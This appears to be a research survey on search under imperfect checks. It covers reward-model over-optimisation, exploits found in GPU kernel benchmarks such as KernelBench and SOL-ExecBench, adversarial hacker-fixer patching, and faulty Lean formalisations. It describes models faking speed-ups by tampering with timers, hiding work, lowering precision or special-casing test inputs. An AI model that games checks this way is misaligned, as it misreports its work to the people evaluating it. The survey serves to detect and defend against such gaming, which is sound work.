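Yu, Li and Wang compared guided search with plain repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions, from 1 to 32. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, DeepSeekMath and Mistral. With one finished solution, guided search was clearly better, leading by more than 20 points with process reward models on GSM8K. Plain sampling caught up by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On the harder MATH problems, plain sampling overtook search guided by outcome value models at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

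The gap was larger on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath with an outcome value model, the difference in coverage between guided search and plain sampling was:

| Difficulty of the MATH problem | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
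| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The last row is what one would expect if errors grow with distance from the training data, although the generator also had less relevant training there.

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, there was a step at which valid partial solutions existed and the scorer discarded them all. Raising the number of candidates in the first selection, up to 256, gave more problems at least one valid candidate, but the scorer's success at keeping one improved little, stalled or declined.

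The comparison favors guided search in one way, because guided search wrote eight candidates for every one it kept and so needed more computation per finished solution. But it also favors plain sampling, because coverage leaves out the step of picking the correct solution. If only a learned scorer is available to pick it, plain sampling loses part of its lead, and these results don't show how much. Plain sampling is the better choice when an exact checker or a good test suite can check the finished solutions.

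### Remedies and what they assume

Each of the common remedies works only if the scorer's errors have a particular form:

| Remedy | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | Lowers the scores of unusual outputs | Exploits look unusual and good outputs don't |
| Budget cap | Stops at the N that worked best on labelled examples | New prompts resemble the labelled ones |
| Hedged selection | Chooses at random, with better odds for higher scores | The scorer is right in general but unreliable near the top |
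| Ensemble | Combines the scores of several models | The models make different errors |
| Judge as filter | Rejects bad outputs and leaves the ranking to another score | The judge can recognise a bad output, and another score exists |

Pessimism extends the correction from the Gaussian example, where shrinking the less reliable scores could change the winner. Yu, Wu and Block need an estimate of reliability for each output. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. On an unusual answer the small network predicts these features badly, and the search subtracts a multiple of its squared error from the score. The small network learned only from GSM8K problems, so the other two columns test it on unfamiliar tasks:

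| Selection rule at N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three, but on two of them, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better. The experiment therefore supports the claim that typical answers to these problems tend to be correct more strongly than the claim that pessimism can compensate for a poor scorer. A record-breaking construction is unusual by definition, so the penalty would count against it in a search.

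Yu, Wu and Block also describe an earlier form of pessimism from Huang and colleagues, which limits how much the selected outputs as a whole may differ from the generator's usual outputs. They consider it too cautious because it treats all unusual outputs alike, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them.

Gui, Shao and colleagues compared a budget cap with hedged selection. They set the cap and the strength of the hedge on half of the prompts and measured the results on the other half. On the six failing code pairs, both methods raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Across all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.9 points for the cap and 0.7 for the hedge, though the hedge's gain could be due to chance. For four of the six failing pairs, the best budget was a single draw, which means not using the scorer at all. Both methods also need prompts with known correct answers,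 which people who use a learned scorer often don't have.

Ensembles don't need labelled answers, but they need scorers that fail in different ways. In the Gaussian example, best-of-100 with one scorer gave a quality of 1.77. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise this to 2.24. If all the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging four gives 1.97, and adding more can't raise the quality above 2.05. Reward models trained on similar comparisons probably share errors, and Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "do not eliminate reward hacking".

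Using a judge as a filter, as Brown and colleagues suggest, changes which of its errors matter. In their search, the judge's marks were part of a weighted average, so a mark of 0 for cheating didn't exclude a program. If the judge counts for a fifth of the total and its three marks average 0.5, a program that cheats by pairing objects by position totals 0.90, because it gets 1.0 on the computed numbers. An honest program that reaches 8 of 14 targets gets 0.71 on the computed numbers and totals only 0.77, even with full marks from the judge. The cheating program then becomes a parent of later ones, whereas a filter would have removed it.

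A filter also prevents the judge's lucky high scores from affecting the ranking, but it can still let exploits through. If the judge misses 5% of cheating programs, independently each time, a search that produces 100 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and that program may well have a perfect computed score. Requiring several runs of the judge to agree reduces the misses that vary from run to run, but it doesn't help with a type of cheating that the judge never detects.

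## How the failures compare as the search grows

Exploits that a judge misses do more harm in larger searches, and so do other faults in a check, though at very different rates. Comparing the four kinds of objective fairly requires keeping the stated property fixed and changing only the check. For example, the property might be "the program gives the right result for every allowed input". An exact checker might verify a proof of this property, a computed approximation might estimate the program's largest error, a test suite might try some of the inputs, and a learned scorer might predict from the code whether the program is correct.

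| Mechanism | Exact checker | Computed approximation | Partial test suite | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | None, because a pass contains no error to select for | The top score tends to include favourable noise or rounding | A fixed share of the programs that pass is wrong | The top score tends to be an overestimate |
| Extremal | None, because the guarantee covers unusual outputs too | The formula breaks down on outputs unlike those it was built for | If speed also counts, the fastest programs may be those that skip untested cases | The training data contain few outputs like the top-scoring ones |
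| Causal | None, unless the output can change the recorded verdict | The output supplies or alters a figure that the score uses | The program changes the tests or the comparison | Padding raises the score without making the output correct |
| Adversarial | Only through a bug in the checker | The generator infers where the estimate is weak | The generator writes special cases for tests it can read | The generator learns which features the scorer favours |

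### One pool of candidates, four kinds of check

How soon these failures matter depends on how common the faulty outputs are. Suppose a model samples outputs independently for one problem, and 2% are correct. Another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. One in 10,000 exploits an approximate score and outranks everything else. The rest are wrong, fail the tests and get ordinary scores.

With an exact checker, the search fails only if none of the N outputs is correct. It finds a correct one with probability 1 − 0.98^N, which is 87% at N = 100. In the other 13% of runs it returns nothing.

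With the test suite, the first output to pass is correct two-thirds of the time at any N, and this fraction is the ceiling derived earlier. At N = 100, the search returns a correct output in 63% of runs, a wrong one in 32% and nothing in 5%.

Suppose the approximate score ranks every correct output above every ordinary wrong one, and its only fault is the rare exploit. The search returns the exploit whenever it appears, which happens in about 1% of runs at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. It returns a correct output if the draws include at least one correct output and no exploit, which has probability 0.9999^N − 0.9799^N. This probability peaks at 97% when N is about 260.

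The result for a learned scorer depends on where the correct outputs fall in its ranking. In the three cases below, they all fall within the top 4%:

- *Best at the top*: the top 1% are all correct, as are a third of the next 3%.
- *Evenly mixed*: half of the top 4% are correct, at every level.
- *Worst at the top*: the top 0.1% are all wrong, and the correct outputs are spread evenly over the rest of the top 4%.

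The table shows how often each search returns a correct output.

| Check | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Test suite, first output to pass | 2% | 18% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Approximate score | 2% | 18% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Learned scorer, best at the top | 2% | 18% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned scorer, evenly mixed | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
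| Learned scorer, worst at the top | 2% | 17% | 46% | 19% | 0% |

With ten draws, all six searches do almost equally well, because success is limited mainly by how many correct outputs there are to choose from. A trial of that size would give no reason to use an exact checker. At N = 10,000, the success rates range from 0% to 100%. The ranking can also change as N grows. The approximate score does far better than the test suite at N = 100 and far worse at N = 10,000.

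Each row depends on a different assumption. The exact checker's figures hold if it accepts every correct output. If it rejected three out of four, the search would succeed in only 39% of runs at N = 100. The test suite's figures hold if the search treats all passing outputs alike. The approximate score's figures depend on the exploit rate, which can be far higher if the generator can read the score.

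The learned scorer has three rows because each is based on a different assumption about its largest errors, as in the earlier comparison of error tails. All six rows apply only to independent draws, and not to an evolutionary search, where outputs that exploit the objective can be used to generate later ones.

### When the fastest program wins

Many searches look for the fastest program that passes the tests, which can favour wrong programs that skip part of the calculation.

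Suppose that in the same pool, every wrong program that passes the tests is faster than every correct one. The search then returns a wrong program whenever its sample includes one that passes. It returns a correct program in 17% of runs at N = 10, a peak of 39% at about N = 54, 32% at N = 100 and almost none at N = 1,000. The tests are the same as before and two-thirds of the passing programs are still correct, but ranking by speed favors the wrong third, so increasing N past the peak makes the search less likely to return a correct program.

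This is the worst case, since real wrong programs are not always faster, but it explains why *GPU kernels* are useful to measure. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. In each of the 250 problems in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, a language model receives a program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write kernels that give the same results faster.

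KernelBench's objective has three parts. The evaluator runs the reference program and the new program on *sampled inputs*, which are a partial test suite. It accepts the new program if the results agree within a *numerical tolerance*, which is a computed approximation. A *timer*, also a computed approximation, then measures both programs, and the score is the speed-up, the reference program's time divided by the new program's.

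### Speed-ups that shrank

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search for kernels at Sakana AI. In each round, several language models wrote eight kernels. Other language models screened these for errors, and the four most promising ran on a GPU. The prompts for the next round contained up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.

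On 200 KernelBench problems, the average speed-up was 3.13×, well above that of a model another team had trained for the task. But the search had exploited loopholes in the benchmark, sometimes producing fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. When Lange and colleagues excluded the affected problems, the average fell to 1.49×.

A few fake speed-ups are enough to cause such a difference. If the average is an arithmetic mean, seven kernels at 50× among 200 would raise it from 1.49× to about 3.2×. The corrected figure is only approximate, because excluding a problem removes any real speed-up on it along with the fake one.

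Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier Sakana release and arrived at the 31-point overestimate of correctness mentioned above. KernelBench's sampled inputs had different numbers each time but always the same *shape* (the number of rows and columns) and memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape could pass.

Whether such a kernel is an accepted error depends on the stated property. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats writing a kernel for one shape as legitimate, because knowing the sizes in advance lets the compiler produce faster code. All of the 31 points are errors if the property is "right for every shape", but some may not be if it is only "right for this shape".

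Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for speed on a single input shape using their own stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, and then timed them on other shapes. The kernels for two simple operations lost performance on the new shapes, while those for a more complex neural network block kept their advantage.

### What rejected kernels exploited

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from real AI models, gives the most detailed count of exploits. Agents worked on the problems in rounds and could start from valid kernels from earlier rounds. Automatic checks while the kernels ran and a language-model judge that read the code rejected 589 submissions as exploits, or 14.5% of the total.

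| Type of exploit | Submissions | Part of the objective | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than required | 259 | Tolerance | Extremal: beyond some point, extra speed comes from lost accuracy |
| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | Timer | Causal: the reported time changes but the kernel is no faster |
| Hiding work from the timer | 100 | Timer | Causal: the work takes place outside the measured interval |
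| Reusing an earlier result | 67 | Timer and repeated inputs | Causal: the timed run no longer includes the calculation |
| Three rarer types that hide or skip work | 29 | Mostly the timer | Causal |

Lin and colleagues group the exploits by technique, so the mechanisms in the last column are an interpretation. The 29 in the last row is what remains after subtracting the four larger counts from the total.

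The most common type of failure needs no information about the evaluator. A blind search will find it by trying lower precision, which is faster and often stays within the tolerance. Most of the other failures interfere with timing. These are more typical of an informed search because they depend on how the evaluator measures time. Their outputs can also be correct, in which case no amount of extra testing on sampled inputs will reveal them.

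The worked example's rate of one exploit in 10,000 draws would be far too optimistic here. At a rate of 14.5%, ten independent submissions have a 79% chance of including at least one exploit. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the count leaves out undetected exploits and may include legitimate kernels that the judge rejected by mistake.

A kernel can also produce correct outputs without doing what the task requires. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six types of exploit that appeared in training. They include calling the existing library routine instead of writing a new one, and writing a kernel but never using it. Both give correct outputs, so the evaluator has to check which code produced them. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if it observes the submitted kernel running. It also defends against hidden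 work, stored results and tampering with the timer, so these problems aren't specific to NVIDIA's hardware.

### What stronger checks caught

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues re-ran KernelBench on seven models with two changes to the rules. They drew five programs per problem from each model and kept the fastest correct one. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up over PyTorch of 1.43× under the standard rules and 0.88×, a slowdown, under the new ones.

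The first change was to the reference program. KernelBench ran it without TF32, a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent NVIDIA hardware with little loss of accuracy. A kernel that used TF32 looked fast mainly because the reference didn't use it. The second change was to test every kernel on the original inputs, which are usually between 0 and 1, and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

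| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Standard rules | One change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (new tests) | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (new reference) | 0.85× |

For chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the slow reference, which had also inflated the scores of kernels that didn't exploit the tests. For single operations, the new tests mattered more. The most extreme case was a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. All the original test inputs were positive, so the kernel could skip the calculation, and it scored a speed-up of 374×.

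The negative inputs exposed this kernel, but inputs with other shapes would not have, because it took the shortcut only for the tested shape and did the real calculation for any other. So the extra shapes that Zhu and colleagues recommend and the extra values that Zhang and colleagues use each catch some errors that the other misses.

Physical limits provide another check. A kernel has to perform a minimum number of arithmetic operations and move a minimum number of bytes, and the hardware has a maximum rate for each. Lin and colleagues use these figures to calculate the shortest possible time, which is 0.06 milliseconds for one problem. A shorter reported time triggers an audit. This catches the most extreme fakes but misses an exploit whose reported time is slightly above the bound. The bound can also flag a legitimate kernel that takes advantage of repeated input values, because the calculation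 uses only the shapes of the inputs.

Lin and colleagues also convert each running time into a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means matching a fixed baseline. One fake speed-up therefore can't dominate an average of these scores the way a 120× speed-up can dominate an average of raw speed-ups, but the search can still select it as the best result for its own problem.

### What survived them

After Zhang and colleagues made both changes, 453 kernels still beat the reference. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each kernel was legitimate and agreed that six were not. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the six by hand and concluded that two were ordinary kernels written for one shape. Their table therefore lists four genuine exploits, or 0.9% of the 453, although part of their text still refers to six, or 1.3%.

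The errors that remained could exceed either number. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, and GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34. Zhang and colleagues describe the eight as incorrect simplifications whose results happen to stay within the tolerance. By that description, the eight lack the stated property, and counting them brings the total to 12, or 2.6%. Most of the 34 differ from the reference only in special cases such as undefined values.

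One of the four "genuine" exploits is also debatable. The kernel computes running products and stops when the product reaches zero. For finite inputs, every later product is zero too, so the results are correct. But on the test inputs the product reaches zero after about 150 of 32,768 numbers, so the kernel looks much faster than it would be on inputs whose product stays nonzero. The problem is the inputs chosen for timing, which a better correctness test wouldn't catch.

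Of the other three, two passed because their errors fell within the tolerance. One used the wrong numbers in an average over about a billion random terms, where the differences almost cancelled out. The other started a 512-step calculation from the wrong values, which hardly affected the final result. The third took a shortcut that is right unless a group in the data is empty, and no test input had an empty group.

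Zhang and colleagues dealt with all four by asking the models for new kernels without showing them how the benchmark generates its inputs. The new kernels didn't have these faults, but the check is unchanged and would still accept the old kernels.

A stricter tolerance can catch errors that a looser one misses, but it can also reject correct kernels, because rounding often makes their results differ slightly from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the check rejected valid kernels, and the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed-up on these problems looked better, rising from 0.90× to 1.25×, because the problems that dropped out were mostly ones where its kernels were slow.

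Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, argues that the tolerance should follow from the number format, the calculation's sensitivity to rounding, and the accuracy the user needs. Setting it from one implementation's measured error is circular, because that implementation is then guaranteed to pass. Lin and colleagues set many of their tolerances in roughly this way, by running the reference repeatedly and adding a 25% margin. Veit also recommends testing every check on a kernel that passes basic tests but is known to violate the requirement, and treating the check as too weak if it accepts that kernel.

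### Does patching converge?

Each of these repairs removes some exploits, but repeated repairs may not remove them all. The risk to a search depends on the exploit rate and the number of draws. A patch that lowers the rate from one in 10,000 draws to one in a million lets a search make about 10,000 draws, instead of 100, before the risk of an exploit reaches 1%. Patching therefore allows larger searches at the same risk, but any rate above zero still limits their size.

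*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates the process. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass a check without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the check to reject the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

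They ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems, which all share one evaluator. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, and the hacker could read the evaluator's code. To measure the result, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 133 attempts to carry out 15 published exploits on one problem. Zhong and colleagues scored the same kernels against the evaluator at different stages:

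| Round | Exploits accepted, as the loop left the check | Honest kernels accepted | Exploits accepted after later relaxation | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 62% | 98% | n/a | n/a |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle columns show that a low exploit rate can be misleading by itself. At rounds 5, 8 and 13, the patched evaluator also rejected every honest kernel. Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution in place of a solver to save computation. The reference solution didn't load custom kernels by the standard method, so it kept passing when the patches blocked that method. The fixer corrected this at round 11, but later patches from other problems overwrote the correction.

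Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax the two patches responsible, and they relaxed the earlier rounds in the same way. With honest kernels passing again, the share of exploits accepted was 17% at round 2, 41% at round 5, and zero from round 8. The success rate of unaided attacks also fell to zero, from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7 before patching.

This is good evidence that patching can stop known exploits and some new ones from stronger models. It doesn't show that the exploit rate is zero, because an attack counted as successful only if its reported speed-up was at least 12×. Zhong and colleagues chose this cut-off partly to leave out kernels that gained 10× to 12× through lower precision, which they consider arguably legitimate. But lower precision was the most common exploit in NVIDIA's count, and a search would still select a false speed-up of 3×.

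The number of attempts also limits the conclusion. If the 133 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search with 100 attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. But the attempts repeat 15 strategies, so they cover fewer possibilities than 133 independent attempts would.

The hacker was still finding new exploits when the loop ended after 14 rounds. One exploit slowed down the reference instead of speeding up the kernel, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862×. Models that couldn't read the evaluator's code made 49 attempts on the same problem, and none of the attempts found this exploit.

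A loop that stops finding exploits hasn't necessarily removed them all. When the hacker couldn't read the code and patches weren't shared between problems, the loop stopped finding exploits after two rounds. The resulting evaluator still accepted 52% of the published exploits, and Claude Opus 4.7's unaided attacks succeeded as often as before patching. A stronger hacker may therefore find exploits that the one in the loop missed.

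Patching worked less well on Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, most of which have their own tests. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, for example, the new tests rejected valid solutions that improved a statistical model in a way the patch hadn't allowed for.

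The remaining exploits were concentrated in some of the tasks. If every task had the same 17% risk per attempt, three attempts would have broken 42% of the tasks, but they broke 30%. Further attempts are likely to keep succeeding on the weak tasks, so the average rate understates the risk for those tasks and overstates it for the others.

Isolation can block whole groups of exploits at once, while a patch often blocks only one. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. Lin and colleagues also isolate each submission, but still have people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits occasionally appear. Their protections also forbid kernels from running several queues of work at once, which rules out some legitimate designs along with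 the hidden work.

Some errors remain no matter how the check is patched. One Terminal Bench task requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. A check based only on that result must accept both methods or reject both, so the evaluator would need access to the underlying storage to tell them apart.

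## What the word "verifiable" leaves out

Many people would still call that file-deletion task verifiable, because a program can judge the result without human help. The word spread through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a model on the verdicts of an automatic check. Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR with their Tülu 3 language models in 2024. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains that the check, called the *verifier*, compares the model's response with a known solution or runs its code against tests.

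Outside training, researchers also use "verifiable" for checks with very different guarantees. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) writes that two benchmarks of unsolved mathematical problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, make their problems verifiable by asking for an object that a computer can test. But passing those tests is evidence rather than proof, and in July 2026 two problems were dropped from FrontierMath: Open Problems because their verifiers were too unreliable at detecting correct solutions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean and maintained by Google DeepMind, relies instead on Lean's kernel and calls its verdict "an indisputable ground truth".

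### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a result verifiable may be making any of three claims:

- *Automation*: the check runs without a person.
- *Soundness*: every output that passes has the stated property.
- *Fidelity*: the stated property is what the user wanted.

Soundness means no accepted errors come from the checking gap, and fidelity means there is no specification gap. The sorting check with twenty short lists is automatic but not sound. A proof that a program always returns a list in ascending order is sound, but the requirement lacks fidelity because a program that always returns an empty list also meets it.

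In ordinary English, a verifiable claim is one that somebody can show to be true. Readers who learn that a model has produced verified solutions will therefore tend to assume that they solve the problem people care about, but the developer may only have meant that a program checked them. The word can mean either that the check is automated, which is easy to confirm by running it, or that the check is faithful to the problem, which is what the user needs.

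Moya and colleagues cite a study by Helff and colleagues in which this difference mattered. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but models trained with RLVR often just listed the label of each example. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether an answer labelled the given examples correctly, which they did. A more careful check of the same property would also accept them, but testing them on new examples would show that they don't generalize.

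Soundness is also easy to get if one may choose the property. Any score is exact for the property "gets this score", just as a docking program is exact for its own output. A developer can make the sorting check sound without changing any code by changing the requirement from "sorts every list" to "sorts these twenty lists". The program that sorts only ten numbers then has the stated property, but the checking gap has become a specification gap of the same size, so the user is no better off. Exactness is therefore not evidence that the property matches the intent unless one also knows how someone chose the property.

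### How formal statements go wrong

Formal mathematics is a good place to study fidelity because the kernel, apart from occasional bugs, removes the checking gap. Most of the remaining errors are *misformalisations*, formal statements whose meaning differs from that of the informal problem. *Formal Conjectures* divides them into three levels. At the *translation* level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version differs from it. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement is accurate but omits details. At the *source* level, the informal text itself differs from what its author intended.

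Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations so far:

| Level | Type | Fixed cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | Misplaced brackets put "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version left out a condition that the source states |
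| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source meant "for all sufficiently large N" without writing it |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A later paper dropped "at most" from a condition |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source omitted an upper bound, which made the problem trivial |

About 87% of the fixes were at the translation level, where a reviewer can compare the Lean version with an explicit text. The other levels are harder to check for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject, so their smaller share may partly reflect errors that nobody has noticed yet.

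A small error in a definition can change a problem completely. The faulty definition of "all coefficients are odd" included the zero coefficients that every polynomial has above its degree. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any claim about every such polynomial would have been true simply because there were none.

Omitting "sufficiently large" had the opposite effect. The problem, from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of one set and a member of the other must be composite. The Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets contain only 1, so the only sum is 2, which isn't composite. The Lean version can therefore be disproved in one line, but this doesn't help answer Green's question.

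Another risk is that when a problem asks for a value, the solver can change the question by choosing the answer's number type. In Lean, dividing natural numbers drops the remainder, so the answer to "1/2 × 2 = ?" is 0 for natural numbers and 1 for fractions. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by fixing the answer's type in advance. But Lean still can't establish that an answer is informative. If asked for the smallest n with some property, a solver could define its answer as "the smallest n with that property" and prove only that such an n exists.

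The project's main defence is to prove simple facts about each new definition. These tests and supporting facts make up 36% of its statements. For example, an attempt to prove that a particular polynomial has only odd coefficients would have failed under the faulty definition. People who know both Lean and the subject also review every contribution.

Even so, errors remain, and the 291 fixes don't give an error rate because they include only the errors that people found. An audit of 100 statements from one frozen version, half of them solved research problems and half simpler ones, found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their source. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements let a model get credit for proving less than the source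 problem requires.

### Four Erdős problems

Trying to formalise a problem can reveal that its informal wording is incomplete. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are (k−2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k−2 divides them. Several attempts to write this in Lean led the maintainer of the Erdős problems website to add three conditions:

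- k is greater than 3. If k were 3, the values would have to be free of all prime factors, which leaves only 1 and −1.
- No prime has a (k−2)th power that divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer is trivially no.
- k is not a power of two.

Here the formal work improved the informal problem before a search could exploit the gap.

Problem 728 became clear only after someone had a proof. It asks how far a + b can exceed n if a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!. The website's version asked for an excess larger than a multiple of log n, with a and b above some fixed fraction of n. If that fraction is below 1, a = b = n meets these conditions for large n, because the two factorial products are identical and the excess is n, far more than any fixed multiple of log n. *Formal Conjectures* classes this as the only mathematical error among its 291 cases.

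*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that version. Users of the website's forum agreed to count it as a partial result and identified the version they thought should count as the problem. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof.

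The second theorem keeps the excess between two chosen multiples of log n, and keeps a and b below a fixed fraction of n, which rules out a = b = n. Mathematicians now regard it as a full solution. Lean accepted both proofs, so people who knew the subject had to discuss which theorem solved the problem.

The Lean statement of problem 124 had an unintended extra assumption, which made the theorem weaker. The kernel would have accepted a proof that relied on this assumption, even though such a proof wouldn't have answered Erdős's question. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the proof that Boris Alexeev obtained with Aristotle didn't use the assumption, so it still holds when the assumption is deleted.

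A correct formal statement can also cover only one reading of an ambiguous problem. AlphaProof Nexus, a proof-search system from Google DeepMind, tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom report that these nine belong to seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously solved. One part of problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". The system disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remains open. Both counts are accurate, but a headline reporting nine could easily mislead readers.

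### Why solved statements are more often faulty

If faults make some statements much easier to solve, a search will solve a larger share of the faulty statements than of the sound ones, so faulty statements will be more common among its successes than in the original list.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of 1,000 open conjectures have faulty formal statements, and that a search solves half of the faulty ones but only 1% of the sound ones. It solves 25 faulty statements and 9.5 sound ones on average, so about 72% of the solved statements are faulty. In general, the odds that a solved statement is faulty are the odds in the original list multiplied by the ratio of the faulty statements' solve rate to the sound statements' solve rate. Here the original odds are 5 to 95 and the ratio is 50, which gives odds of 50 to 19.

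The search budget changes this share. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10% chance of solving a faulty statement and a 0.1% chance of solving a sound one, with independent attempts:

| Attempts per statement | Faulty statements solved | Sound statements solved | Share of solved statements that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 84% |
| 10 | 33 | 9 | 77% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 601 | 8% |

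The earliest successes are the least trustworthy here because the search solves the faulty statements first, whereas with partial test suites the later successes were less trustworthy. The improvement in the lower rows depends on the search eventually solving the sound statements. If it can't solve any of them, every success will come from a misformalised statement, however large the budget.

*Formal Conjectures* describes such a pattern. AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in the repository, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations. The paper gives no count, so it supports the direction of the effect but not the 72% figure. The project now inspects every claimed solution of an open conjecture by hand.

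The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from another set of problems. AlphaProof Nexus also attempted 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and resolved 44. Adamczewski reports that a person reviewed all 44 and found no misformalisation. If solved statements were faulty at a rate of even 7%, the chance that all 44 would be sound would be only about 4%. If the review was reliable, this result rules out a share of 72%.

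The assumptions behind the 72% don't fit these conjectures. If 5% of the 492 statements had been faulty and the system had solved half of those, the review should have found about 12. Faults may have been rarer because conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, which leave less room for mistakes than definitions that build on many others. The sound statements were also easier than in the example. The researchers had used Gemini to pick conjectures that were good candidates for automated proof and not famous, and the system solved 9% of them.

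Adamczewski still thinks it likely that some of the 492 statements are misformalised, and that those are easier to solve than the rest. When he later ran general language models on the same set, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147, more than three times the earlier number. The clean review doesn't cover the additional solutions. At least five of the statements had an unusual defect that made comparator reject proofs SafeVerify had accepted, although the defect doesn't necessarily mean they misstate the conjectures.

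The selection effect is therefore a reason to review the solved statements, but it does not justify assuming that most of them are faulty. Reviewing only the solved statements also takes far less work than reviewing the whole list.

### What a check's own record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that a search can't, in general, find the errors it has accepted by analysing its own logs. They study training, but their main argument holds for a fixed model, so it also applies to search.

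Two users could run the same sorting search with the same check and random seed, and so get the same programs and the same check results. Suppose the first user sorts only lists of up to ten numbers, while the second needs to sort longer ones. Every program that passes the check may work for the first user even though some fail for the second. An alarm based only on the search's record must go off for both users or for neither, so it will either give the first user a false alarm or miss the second user's errors.

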